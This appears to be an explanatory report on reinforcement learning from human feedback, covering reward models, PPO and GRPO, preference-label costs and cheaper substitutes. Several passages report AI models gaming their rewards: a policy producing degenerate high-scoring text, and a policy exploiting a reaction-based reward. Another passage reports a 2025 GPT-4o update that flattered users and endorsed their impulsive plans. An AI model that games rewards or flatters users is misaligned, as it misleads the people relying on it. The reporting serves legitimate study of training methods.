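# Can cheaper methods replace reinforcement learning from human feedback on open-ended tasks, and what do preference labels cost?

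## How preference training works and why open-ended tasks use it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about its answers. People read two answers to the same request and record which one is better. A second model learns to predict those choices, and training then pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI built ChatGPT this way, and developers of other leading chat models, including Anthropic and Meta, also adopted the method. The judgements are expensive because somebody has to read and weigh every pair. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, the researcher Nathan Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at about $500,000. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper substitutes, such as an AI judge, a written checklist, a simpler training rule or a stock of good answers to copy.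 Whether any of these can replace people's comparisons depends on what the comparisons contribute.

### Tasks that no program can mark

A one-line program can grade a chatbot's answer to 17 times 24 by checking whether it is 408. No such program exists for a letter of condolence to a colleague whose father has just died, because thousands of different letters would serve. A program could count the words or confirm that the colleague's name appears, but neither check would distinguish a kind letter from a cold one.

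*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) calls a task verifiable when there is a definitive ground truth to measure an answer against, as with a sum or a piece of code that has to run. An open-ended task has many acceptable answers and no program that can check them. Its answers can also succeed in part, as *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) stresses. The letter may strike the right tone but invent a memory of the father, and a single pass or fail would not show which part succeeded. Such requests are common. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sorted the prompts that OpenAI's customers had typed into early instruction-following models. About 57% asked for open-ended generation or brainstorming, compared with about 18% for classification and question answering.

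In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that training a model only on tasks a program can check improved its conversation, but less than training on chat prompts scored by a model of human preferences. They used a small base model with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Every run had 5,000 prompts and the same reinforcement learning algorithm, and only the kind of prompt and the source of the reward varied. They measured conversation with AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses an AI judge to compare a model's answers with a fixed opponent's and corrects for length. The base model won 4.3% of comparisons. This rose to 29.9% after training on maths problems with an automatic checker, 35.1% after training on checkable questions from many subjects, and 61.2% after training on the chat prompts.

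Training on checkable tasks also improves conversation, but only about halfway to the level of the chat-trained model. A model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts did no better, scoring 30.3%. The preference-based reward also needed suitable prompts, since it gave only 34.3% when used on maths problems. The chat-trained model was almost as good at mathematics as the maths-trained one, scoring 79.2% on a standard test against 79.8%. The judge in the conversation tests was a language model that may favour the same kinds of answers as the reward, so the direction of the gap is more certain than its size.

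### Why people compare answers instead of writing them

The developer could also pay people to write good letters and train the model to copy them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives two reasons why this falls short. Good written answers are slow and costly to collect at scale, and qualities such as tone, politeness or creativity are hard to pin down in one "correct" response. Choosing between answers is easier than writing one. Someone who would struggle for half an hour to write a condolence letter can quickly see that a letter offering to take over the colleague's Thursday meetings is better than one explaining the stages of grief.

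Preference training predates chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach simulated robots behaviour that people can recognise but cannot demonstrate, such as a backflip by a robot with a body quite unlike a human's. They showed contractors pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and asked which was better. The contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average, and in some domains they found comparing clips easier than giving an absolute score.

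*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same asymmetry can hold for the models. On many problems, a rule that recognises a good answer is simpler than a rule that produces one, and so is easier to learn from a limited set of labels. The paper calls this difference a generation-verification gap.

Preference labels, which record which of two answers to a prompt a labeller preferred, are noisy even if they are easier to give. In Ouyang and colleagues' project, two labellers who compared the same pair of answers agreed about 73% of the time. The training method has to allow for this noise.

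### The three stages of RLHF

Standard RLHF has three stages, and the usual reference point is the version that Ouyang and colleagues used to build OpenAI's InstructGPT models. They started from GPT-3, which was trained to continue text from the internet but often failed to follow instructions.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whose example answers covered about 13,000 prompts. The model learns to predict each answer one token at a time, where a token is roughly the size of a short word. After this stage, the model writes a letter when asked for one, but it has not been trained on which of two plausible letters is better, or on what to avoid.

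Comparisons supply that information in the second stage. For each of about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine answers from the model. Ranking saves effort, because an ordering of nine answers contains 36 pairs. On these pairs OpenAI trained a reward model: a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, the score of an answer. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

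$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $A$ and $B$ are two answers to it, and $r(x,A)$ is the reward model's score for $A$. The left-hand side is the probability that a labeller prefers $A$ to $B$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and $e$ is a constant, about 2.718. If the two answers have equal scores, each is preferred half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has about a 73% chance of being preferred, rising to about 88% for a 2-point lead and 95% for a 3-point lead. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

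Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible under this formula. For each pair, training tries to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the model scored the preferred letter 1 point above the other, and 1.31 if it scored that letter 1 point below, which leads to a larger correction.

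The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and a reward of 4 means nothing by itself. It also gives each answer a single score for everybody. Swamy and colleagues note that this assumption is unreasonable once the labels come from many people, as they must at scale, because people's tastes differ. In practice the approximation held up fairly well for InstructGPT. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on labellers whose choices were not used in training, the models predicted 69.6% of the choices correctly, against 72.4% for the labellers whose choices were used. That is close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with each other.

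The third stage is reinforcement learning. The language model in training, which researchers call the policy, receives a prompt and writes an answer; the reward model scores it; and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Then the cycle starts again with the changed policy. Ouyang and colleagues used an algorithm named PPO (proximal policy optimization) for this and ran it on about 31,000 prompts. No person labels anything at this stage. The goal is to maximise

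$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, $D$ is the collection of prompts, $x$ is a prompt from it, $\pi$ is the policy, and $y$ is an answer that the policy writes to $x$. The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the policy from the end of supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over answers that the policy writes, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer is under the policy than under the reference model. It is zero when the two models agree. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of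 the penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an answer that is 100 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model receives a penalty of about 0.46, and the gain in reward has to outweigh it.

The KL penalty exists because a reward model only approximates human judgment, and a policy can find text that scores well but that people would rate poorly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a run that rewarded positive sentiment and had no KL penalty. The policy reached a high average score of about 8 with passages such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" This is an extreme case of over-optimization, in which the score rises while the quality that people care about does not. Developers can choose the penalty's strength, $\beta$. Yin and colleagues set it to zero in their short runs and still got large gains in conversation.

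### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

The reward model, like the cheaper methods now proposed to replace RLHF, began as a way to save labour. Reinforcement learning needs a score for everything the learner tries, and Christiano and colleagues judged it prohibitively expensive to have people score hundreds or thousands of hours of a robot's or game player's experience. They instead trained a model to predict people's choices and used it to supply the scores. People then had to judge less than 1% of the learner's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a backflip.

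Researchers applied the method to language models in 2019, first to continue texts in a given style and to write summaries. InstructGPT extended it to a wide range of requests in 2022. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

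Those figures also include the effect of the demonstrations. A better measure of what the comparisons added is InstructGPT's win rate of about 73% against a model of the same size trained only with supervised fine-tuning. This still doesn't show whether comparisons are the best use of money, because InstructGPT was trained with rankings on 33,000 prompts that the other model never received, and nobody tested the effect of spending the same sum on more demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that comparisons were not necessarily the most efficient signal, and suggested that labellers might edit answers or write critiques of them.

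OpenAI announced later in 2022 that it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight differences in how it collected the data. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) recalls that many companies then thought supervised fine-tuning was enough, and that the companies that adopted RLHF early came out ahead. By 2026, developers used RLHF as one of many training stages, alongside a great deal of reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks. Even DeepSeek R1, a model known for its training on checkable reasoning problems, finished with a stage that included preference reward models. Lambert concludes that developers cannot easily dispense with "RLHF and related methods". Some of those related methods omit half of the pipeline, however, so it remains unclear which parts of the pipeline produce the benefit.

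### The four parts that a replacement can remove

A cheaper method can remove the human labeller, the reward model, the online sampling loop, or the need for comparisons. Each change saves a different cost, and many proposals make several of these changes.

An AI judge, a language model that compares or scores answers, can replace the human labeller while the rest of the pipeline stays the same. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In some methods, the model being trained produces its own labels. Both approaches reduce spending on human labellers, but the labels then contain the model's errors instead of the human's.

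A reward model trained on a limited set of labels can score an unlimited number of new answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and fits the policy directly to the labels, but the developer still has to obtain them. Swamy and colleagues point to a series of comparisons in which training with a reward model worked better than fitting the policy directly, even though a reward model can lose information from the labels and cannot add any. They attribute this to the generation-verification gap.

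In online sampling, the model writes new answers throughout training, so the feedback always applies to its current behavior. Offline training uses a fixed set of answers written beforehand, which avoids the computation needed to generate new ones. DPO in its basic form uses neither online sampling nor a reward model, but a method can use one without the other. In rejection sampling, which Lambert describes as the most basic RLHF technique, the model writes a batch of answers and the developer fine-tunes it on those the reward model scores highest. This involves no reinforcement learning. Conversely, an AI judge can compare new answers throughout training without a reward model.

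Models can also be trained without comparisons. Supervised fine-tuning needs only good answers to copy, written by people or by a stronger model. Using a stronger model's answers is a form of distillation. A rubric, a written list of criteria, lets a judge score an answer without comparing it with another. For the condolence letter, the criteria might be that the writer mentions the father, offers specific help and gives no advice. A person or model still has to write the criteria and check each letter against them.

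## What human preference labels cost

A human preference label costs about $1 or more in 2026, and sometimes more than $10 per prompt, according to Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation*. A leading AI model supplies one for less than a cent. The price of a human label depends mainly on how long a person takes to compare two answers and on their pay. A usable label costs more than a single judgment because developers discard some labels, pay several people to judge the same pair, and need new labels when the model changes.

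### The price of one comparison

Text takes longer to compare than Christiano and colleagues' video clips, which took raters only a few seconds per pair. At 240 words a minute, a typical reading speed, a rater needs two and a half minutes just to read two 300-word condolence letters. Legal and medical answers take longer still, because the rater has to check their claims.

Pay varies even more than time. The *Freelance AI Training Jobs Guide* from Mercor, which supplies AI developers with contractors, puts average pay for freelance AI trainers at $31 an hour in early 2026. That average includes some specialists, so generalists probably earn less. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks job advertisements, including those for experts. On 4 December 2026, the median advertised rate for law roles ranged from $20 an hour on the lowest-paying platform to $141 on the highest. For medicine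 and nursing, it ranged from $37 to $180. Some of this gap may reflect the countries where each platform hires. Individual offers can be higher still. In October, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) described advertisements offering a civil rights attorney up to $400 an hour.

The developer also pays the vendor's margin on top of the worker's wage. Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to the Chinese-language article *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Mercor's gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. At a 33% margin, the developer pays about $1.50 for every dollar a worker earns. The table applies that ratio to each wage.

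| Worker | Hourly pay | Hourly price to the developer | 2-minute label | 5-minute label | 10-minute label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average freelance AI trainer | $31 | $46.50 | $1.55 | $3.88 | $7.75 |
| Law, lowest-paying platform | $20 | $30.00 | $1.00 | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| Law, highest-paying platform | $141 | $211.50 | $7.05 | $17.63 | $35.25 |
| Medicine, lowest-paying platform | $37 | $55.50 | $1.85 | $4.63 | $9.25 |
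| Medicine, highest-paying platform | $180 | $270.00 | $9.00 | $22.50 | $45.00 |

These estimates fit Lambert's range. A dollar buys about 77 seconds of the average freelancer's time, enough to compare two short answers but not two 300-word letters. Ten dollars buys nearly 13 minutes of that freelancer's time, or just over two minutes of a doctor's time at the top rate. A $10 label could therefore be a careful judgement by a generalist or a hurried one by an expert. The estimates are rough because the advertised rates also cover other work, such as writing difficult problems, and other vendors may keep a different share.

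Ranking several answers at once lowers the price per pair. If the average freelancer takes 15 minutes to rank nine answers, the developer pays $11.63 for 36 pairs, or 32 cents each. But those pairs all concern one prompt and the same nine answers, so the reward model learns less from them than it would from 36 pairs on separate prompts.

### What a contract buys

Developers usually buy labels in bulk from a vendor. In *Preference Data*, Lambert describes a six-week contract for $500,000, which is one of the smaller ones. That would buy 500,000 labels at $1 each or 50,000 at $10, but many would never help train the finished model.

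The vendor delivers the labels in weekly batches, and developers throw out a larger share of the early ones because the two sides are still working out what the instructions mean. For example, raters told to prefer the warmer condolence letter might choose whichever has the most adjectives. The developer would then rewrite the instructions, and the labels already delivered would be of little use. Lambert writes that teams hope to see the data improving the model by the fourth or fifth week.

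Preference labels become less useful as the model changes. They work best on on-policy data, meaning answers from the model being trained or a closely related one, because models differ in how they tend to answer. Suppose early raters marked down letters that explained the stages of grief, and the next version of the model stopped writing them. More labels on the old letters would teach it almost nothing, and nobody would yet have judged the faults in its new ones. Developers therefore collect labels in rounds. Meta used 14 rounds for its Llama 2 chat models.

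Vendors schedule their workers weeks or months ahead, so a team cannot easily pause a contract until its model is ready. Lambert describes newcomers who reach the final weeks of a contract without any improvement and have to keep buying labels on answers from a model they do not trust. Some vendors have failed to deliver until the customer threatened legal or financial action. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on preference data they never use in a final model. This is an insider's impression, not a measured loss rate, but it suggests that a budget should allow for waste.

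### A budget for 50,000 comparisons

If a developer wants 50,000 usable comparisons and has one rater judge each pair, the labels cost $50,000 at $1 each, or $500,000 at $10. Using three raters per pair, so that a majority can settle disagreements, triples the cost. If a fifth of the pairs turn out to be unusable, the developer has to order 62,500 to end up with 50,000. When the model changes, the developer repeats the process on new answers.

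| Plan | Labels bought | Cost at $1 each | Cost at $10 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 pairs, one rater each | 50,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Three raters for each pair | 150,000 | $150,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Enough extra pairs to discard a fifth | 187,500 | $187,500 | $1,875,000 |
| A second round of the same size | 375,000 | $375,000 | $3,750,000 |

The final bill is seven and a half times the first estimate. It covers 100,000 usable comparisons, but only 50,000 of them concern the latest version of the model. If the older ones are out of date, each current comparison has cost $7.50 at the lower price and $75 at the higher one. The total excludes the developer's own staff and the computing needed to generate the answers.

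Published projects range from roughly this size to far larger. The rankings for InstructGPT come to between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. *Llama 2* (Touvron and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons, which would cost between $1.4 million and $14 million at today's prices with one label each. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, contains just over 40,000 comparisons on general, scientific, coding and multilingual prompts. Lambert counts NVIDIA's series among the largest recent releases of human preference data, so outsiders can study only a small part of what the leading developers buy.

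### What raters disagree about, and what they get wrong together

Paying three people per pair makes sense only if it produces better labels. Ouyang and colleagues' figure of 73% agreement between two raters allows a rough calculation. Suppose that every pair has a better answer and that each rater independently picks it with probability $p$. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

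$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.84$$

A single label is then wrong about 16% of the time. A majority vote of three labels is right with probability $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$, or about 93%, so the error rate falls to 7%. Tripling the developer's spending on labels therefore removes a little over half of the errors.

Labeling each pair three times costs about as much as labeling three times as many pairs once, and the larger set is often the better purchase. A reward model learns from all the labels together, so independent mistakes partly cancel out. OpenAI mostly used one contractor per comparison for InstructGPT, to save money. Repeated labels are more useful in a test set, where each error distorts the measurement. They can also reveal pairs on which people's tastes differ. For example, some people want a condolence letter to mention God and others do not. A third vote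 on such a pair shows only which taste was more common among the three labelers.

Collecting more labels does not correct a mistake that most raters share. Lambert lists several such mistakes, including preferring longer answers, certain kinds of formatting, and answers that open well. Raters short of time can see headings and bullet points at a glance, but have to read closely to find an invented memory of the colleague's father. A reward model trained on their choices learns to reward the headings. Lambert considers length and formatting biases easier to detect and reduce than flattery, which instructions to raters often don't account for.

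*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that answers in a preference dataset collected by Anthropic were more likely to be preferred if they matched the user's stated views. One possible remedy is to have one person write the prompt and another judge the answers, since the judge has no opinion at stake. This costs more because the judge has to read someone else's conversation. It also makes long conversations impractical because the writer would have to wait for the judge's verdict before each reply.

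Even so, Lambert describes human labels as noisy but relatively unbiased, and AI labels as consistent but more biased. This rule of thumb suggests that human labels are most useful where a systematic error would do the most damage, although the evidence on flattery shows that human labels have systematic errors too.

Many developers also discard information they have paid for. They ask raters how strongly they prefer one answer over another, often on a five-point or eight-point scale, but reduce the rating to a win or loss before training the reward model. A rater who strongly prefers one answer then contributes the same label as a rater who can barely tell the two apart.

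### Choosing which pairs to label

Some comparisons give a reward model more information than others. If the model already predicts a 95% chance that people will prefer the letter offering practical help to the one about the stages of grief, a label will probably confirm that prediction. A label is more informative when the model gives each letter a 50% chance. One simple measure of a label's value is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is now the predicted chance that the first answer wins. It equals 0.25 for the 50% pair and 0.0475 for the 95% pair, about a fifth as much.

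Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, based a method called Swiss InfoGain on this measure. It borrows from Swiss chess tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar records. The first round pairs items at random. After each round, the method updates the items' ratings and chooses new pairs with a high value of $p(1-p)$. It stops when no informative pairs remain.

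The two researchers tested Swiss InfoGain on 100 simulated items, each with a hidden quality score. A formula decided each comparison, with some randomness and some ties. The researchers then measured how closely the estimated scores matched the hidden ones. Swiss InfoGain needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. The standard approach, which fits a Bradley-Terry model to random pairs, needed more than 17,500 to produce a closer match, so Swiss InfoGain used about 86% fewer.

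That figure does not apply directly to chatbots. In the experiment, each of the 100 items appeared in about 50 of the 2,500 comparisons. A developer normally has only a few answers to each prompt and cannot sensibly compare answers to different prompts, such as a condolence letter and a recipe. The experiment also involved no people, no text and no reward model that had to score unseen answers. Real raters would probably take longer over close pairs, and since the method selects those pairs, its labels would cost more. A vendor would also have to return the results of each round before the next could begin.

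Policy-Interpolated Learning for Aligned Feedback (PILAF) deals with an earlier step, writing the answers to be compared. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) argue that the answers in a useful pair should be close in quality, so that the outcome is uncertain, and should differ in ways that matter to the model's training. Two nearly identical letters meet only the first condition.

For half of the pairs, PILAF samples both answers from the current policy as usual. For the other half it samples one answer from an exaggerated version of the policy and one from a more cautious version. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, and PILAF adjusts those scores:

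$$h_{+} = (1+\beta)\,h - \beta\,h_{\mathrm{ref}}, \qquad h_{-} = (1-\beta)\,h + \beta\,h_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

Here $h$ is the current policy's score for a token, $h_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model's score, and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. Suppose training has raised the score of the word "Thursday" from 1 to 2 because raters liked specific offers of help. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the exaggerated version scores it 2.1 and the cautious version 1.9. The label then helps show whether the policy should go further in the same direction. With these pairs, generating answers takes about one and a half times as much computation overall, but the number of labels per pair does not change.

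Feng and colleagues tested the sampling method PILAF on an eight-billion-parameter model and 161,000 prompts, using DPO in successive rounds. In the second round, PILAF matched the other sampling methods' final reward with about 40% less training. By the end, the PILAF model had a higher average reward than the model trained with ordinary sampling (−9.80 against −10.16) and had drifted less from the reference model (a KL divergence of 25 against 35).

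Feng and colleagues count the 40% as a saving in labels as well as computing. PILAF is identical to ordinary sampling in the first round, so it can save money only in the second. In the 50,000-comparison budget, a 40% saving in that round would be worth $75,000 at the lower price or $750,000 at the higher one, a fifth of the total bill. The experiment does not establish a saving of this size. Every prompt was labelled before each round of training began, so a developer would save money only by deciding in advance to label fewer. The labels also came from a reward model instead of human raters, and the same model scored the results. Human raters have biases that it may lack, and nobody checked whether people preferred the resulting answers.

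### Whether human data costs more than computing

Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* reports that data-labelling companies earned about 3.1 times as much in 2024 as developers spent on computing to train their leading models. The ratio compares the companies' total revenue, which isn't limited to preference labels, with computing costs for leading models only, so it doesn't show that a cheaper source of preference labels would remove most of the cost of training.

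Zhu and Kang calculated the cost of data by adding up the estimated revenue of major labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. That revenue comes from all the companies' customers, who buy written demonstrations, coding problems and tests as well as comparisons. They calculated the cost of computing by adding up the cost of the final training runs of six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. They left out failed runs, experiments and the cost of building data centres.

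Those omissions are large. The research group Epoch AI cites press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on computing for training in 2024, plus $1 billion, spread over several years, on computing for research. Zhu and Kang quote revenue of about $870 million for Scale AI that year. Sacra's *$350M/year Mercor for human personality* puts Surge's revenue at $1.2 billion, without giving a year. Even if Surge earned all of that in 2024, the two biggest vendors together earned about $2.1 billion from all their customers, less than OpenAI alone spent on computing for training. Counting experiments therefore reverses the conclusion for the industry as a whole.

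Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, and attribute most of the growth to Mercor. The 88-fold figure cannot be the growth in total spending. Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates that Mercor's annualized revenue was only $34.6 million at the end of 2024, a small fraction of Scale's.

Their ratio is more informative about individual projects that start from an existing model. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about $500,000 of computing and about 140,000 training examples for its reinforcement learning. Zhu and Kang assume that a person would charge $100 to produce each example, which gives $14 million, or 28 times the computing cost. In their other case, a model that writes database queries, 600 examples would cost about $60,000, compared with $360 for computing. Both projects trained on problems with checkable answers rather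 than on preference labels, which cost much less than $100 each. At $1 to $10 each, 140,000 labels would cost $140,000 to $1.4 million, or 0.3 to 2.8 times what MiniMax spent on computing. A small team that buys human comparisons can therefore spend more on labels than on computing, although the largest developers do not.

Spending on human data has grown quickly since then. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, and that about 91% of it came from companies that build general-purpose models. Sacra estimates that Mercor's revenue was running at $3 billion a year by the end of October, and that its competitor Handshake AI's was running at $1.1 billion a year in April. These figures are gross, so they include the money Mercor and Handshake pass on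 to workers.

Spending on computing has grown too. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* reported that OpenAI forecast training costs of more than $9 billion in 2025 and up to $19 billion in 2026. Mercor's annual revenue rate, from all of its customers, is about a sixth of that $19 billion. OpenAI's accounts for 2025 also suggest that computing is the dominant cost. TechSpot reported that $10.59 billion of the company's research and development spending went to Microsoft, one of its main suppliers of computing.

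Comparisons make up an unknown share of the human data that developers now buy. Vendors increasingly sell the work of lawyers, doctors and engineers, who may write difficult problems or marking criteria as well as compare answers. Lambert says the other main uses of human data today are new prompts and tasks at the limit of what models can do. In July 2026 Mercor announced that it was buying Deeptune, which builds simulated software in which models practise tasks. Some researchers expect such environments to replace human feedback in certain areas. The growth in vendors' revenue shows that developers still pay heavily for human expertise, but not that they are buying more preference labels.

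### Free ratings from users

A developer with a popular product can collect human judgements without paying raters. Chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and some occasionally show two answers so the user can choose the better one. If users rate 1% of a million daily answers, the developer receives 10,000 ratings a day and passes 50,000 within a week. Users are rating the current model's answers to real requests, which avoids the problem of stale labels.

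User ratings also contain less information than paid comparisons. A thumbs-up rates one answer without comparing it to another, although some training methods, such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, accept single ratings. Few users press the buttons, and those who do may not be typical. Nobody has given them instructions or asked them to check facts, so a user may give a thumbs-up to a confident but wrong answer about a medicine and never discover the mistake.

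In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give an answer a "love" reaction, and combined its score with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with users, the resulting chatbot received 28% more love reactions. This shows that training can use such reactions, but not that the answers became more accurate or useful, because the reward model was trained to predict the same reactions. The researchers also found that the policy could exploit this reward and that they had to balance it carefully against the others.

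Users also give feedback in their replies to a model, for example by complaining or asking for a clearer answer. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu and colleagues extracted such replies from public chat logs and tested whether their content could improve a model. The content helped on a benchmark of short questions written by researchers, but not on one of longer and more complex requests from real users.

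Free ratings from users probably helped make ChatGPT more flattering in April 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings had probably added to the problem because they can favour agreeable answers.

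OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. Since it had changed several things at once, the episode does not show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. A trial with users is a poor safeguard against flattery because people who reward it with a thumbs-up are also likely to prefer the flattering model in the trial.

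## What the reward model and the reinforcement learning loop add to the cost

After buying labels, a developer still has to train a reward model and run reinforcement learning against it. Most of the reinforcement learning time goes to generating answers, and scoring them takes little computing. The loop also increases the need for labels, because the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's answers become less like the ones people compared.

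### Four models in memory

Feng and colleagues note that PPO keeps four language models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model. In each training step, the policy generates answers, the other three models process them, and the algorithm then updates the policy and the value model.

The value model predicts, at every token, the finished answer's score after the KL penalty. PPO compares the actual score with that prediction. Suppose a finished condolence letter scores 3. If the prediction halfway through was 2, PPO makes the tokens that came next more likely, and if it was 4, less likely. To limit each update, PPO stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a set proportion, such as 20%.

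The value model needs a lot of memory because PPO has to train it alongside the policy. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimizer's running averages, while a frozen model takes about 2. The table applies those figures to four models with eight billion parameters each, excluding the memory taken up by the text.

| Model | Memory under PPO | Memory under GRPO |
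|---|---|---|
| Policy (trained) | 128 GB | 128 GB |
| Value model (trained) | 128 GB | none |
| Reference model (frozen) | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| Reward model (frozen) | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| Total | 288 GB | 160 GB |

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the value model. The saving in the table is 44%, in line with the estimate of "close to half" in *What Broke & Why* (2026). GRPO has the policy write a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the group's average:

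$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The result $A_i$, called the advantage, sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages every token in answer $i$. If four letters score 1, 2, 2 and 3, the standard deviation is 0.71, so the best letter has an advantage of 1.41, the worst has −1.41, and the other two have 0. Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise from a reward model. Letters scoring 2.00, 2.01, 2.01 and 2.02 have the same advantages, although readers might not be able to tell them apart. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division.

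DeepSeek compared PPO with GRPO in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and found that PPO did considerably worse with a common default setting but about as well after careful tuning, which takes additional computing. GRPO needs less memory than PPO, but it takes extra time because it has to generate several answers to every prompt. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) puts the usual number at 64 or more. GRPO also needs a reward for every answer, so it saves nothing on labels for open-ended tasks.

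### Most of the time goes on writing answers

Reinforcement learning was a small part of the computing behind InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues report that, for the largest model, PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days, about 12 times the 4.9 used for supervised fine-tuning but less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine running 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second.

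Recent runs can be much larger. Lambert quotes the developers' account of training Olmo 3 Think, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. They tried four settings for supervised fine-tuning, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or about 37,000 GPU-hours in all. They later extended their best reinforcement learning run by 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the fine-tuning would cost about $74,000 and the extension about $226,000. The extension would cost a little under half as much as the $500,000 labelling contract that Lambert describes. It trained the model on checkable problems with long answers, so a run on condolence letters should be cheaper. Lambert also estimates that developing a training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times as much computing as the final runs.

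Generating answers usually takes the most time in a reinforcement learning run. *RollPacker* (2025) reports that, on a task scored by an AI judge, generating answers took 71% of the time, updating the model 22% and scoring 7%. Removing the judge would have shortened that run by 7% at most. A conventional reward model is faster than an AI judge because it scores an answer in one pass. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) calls its scoring time negligible.

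Generation is slow because the policy has to run once for every token it writes. The share of time therefore depends on the length of the answers:

- *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) measured 49% on ordinary production requests and 58% on a version with longer reasoning.
- *History Rhymes* (2025) measured 84% for code and 91% for mathematics when answers could run to 16,000 tokens, and more than 95% when they could run to 32,000 or beyond.

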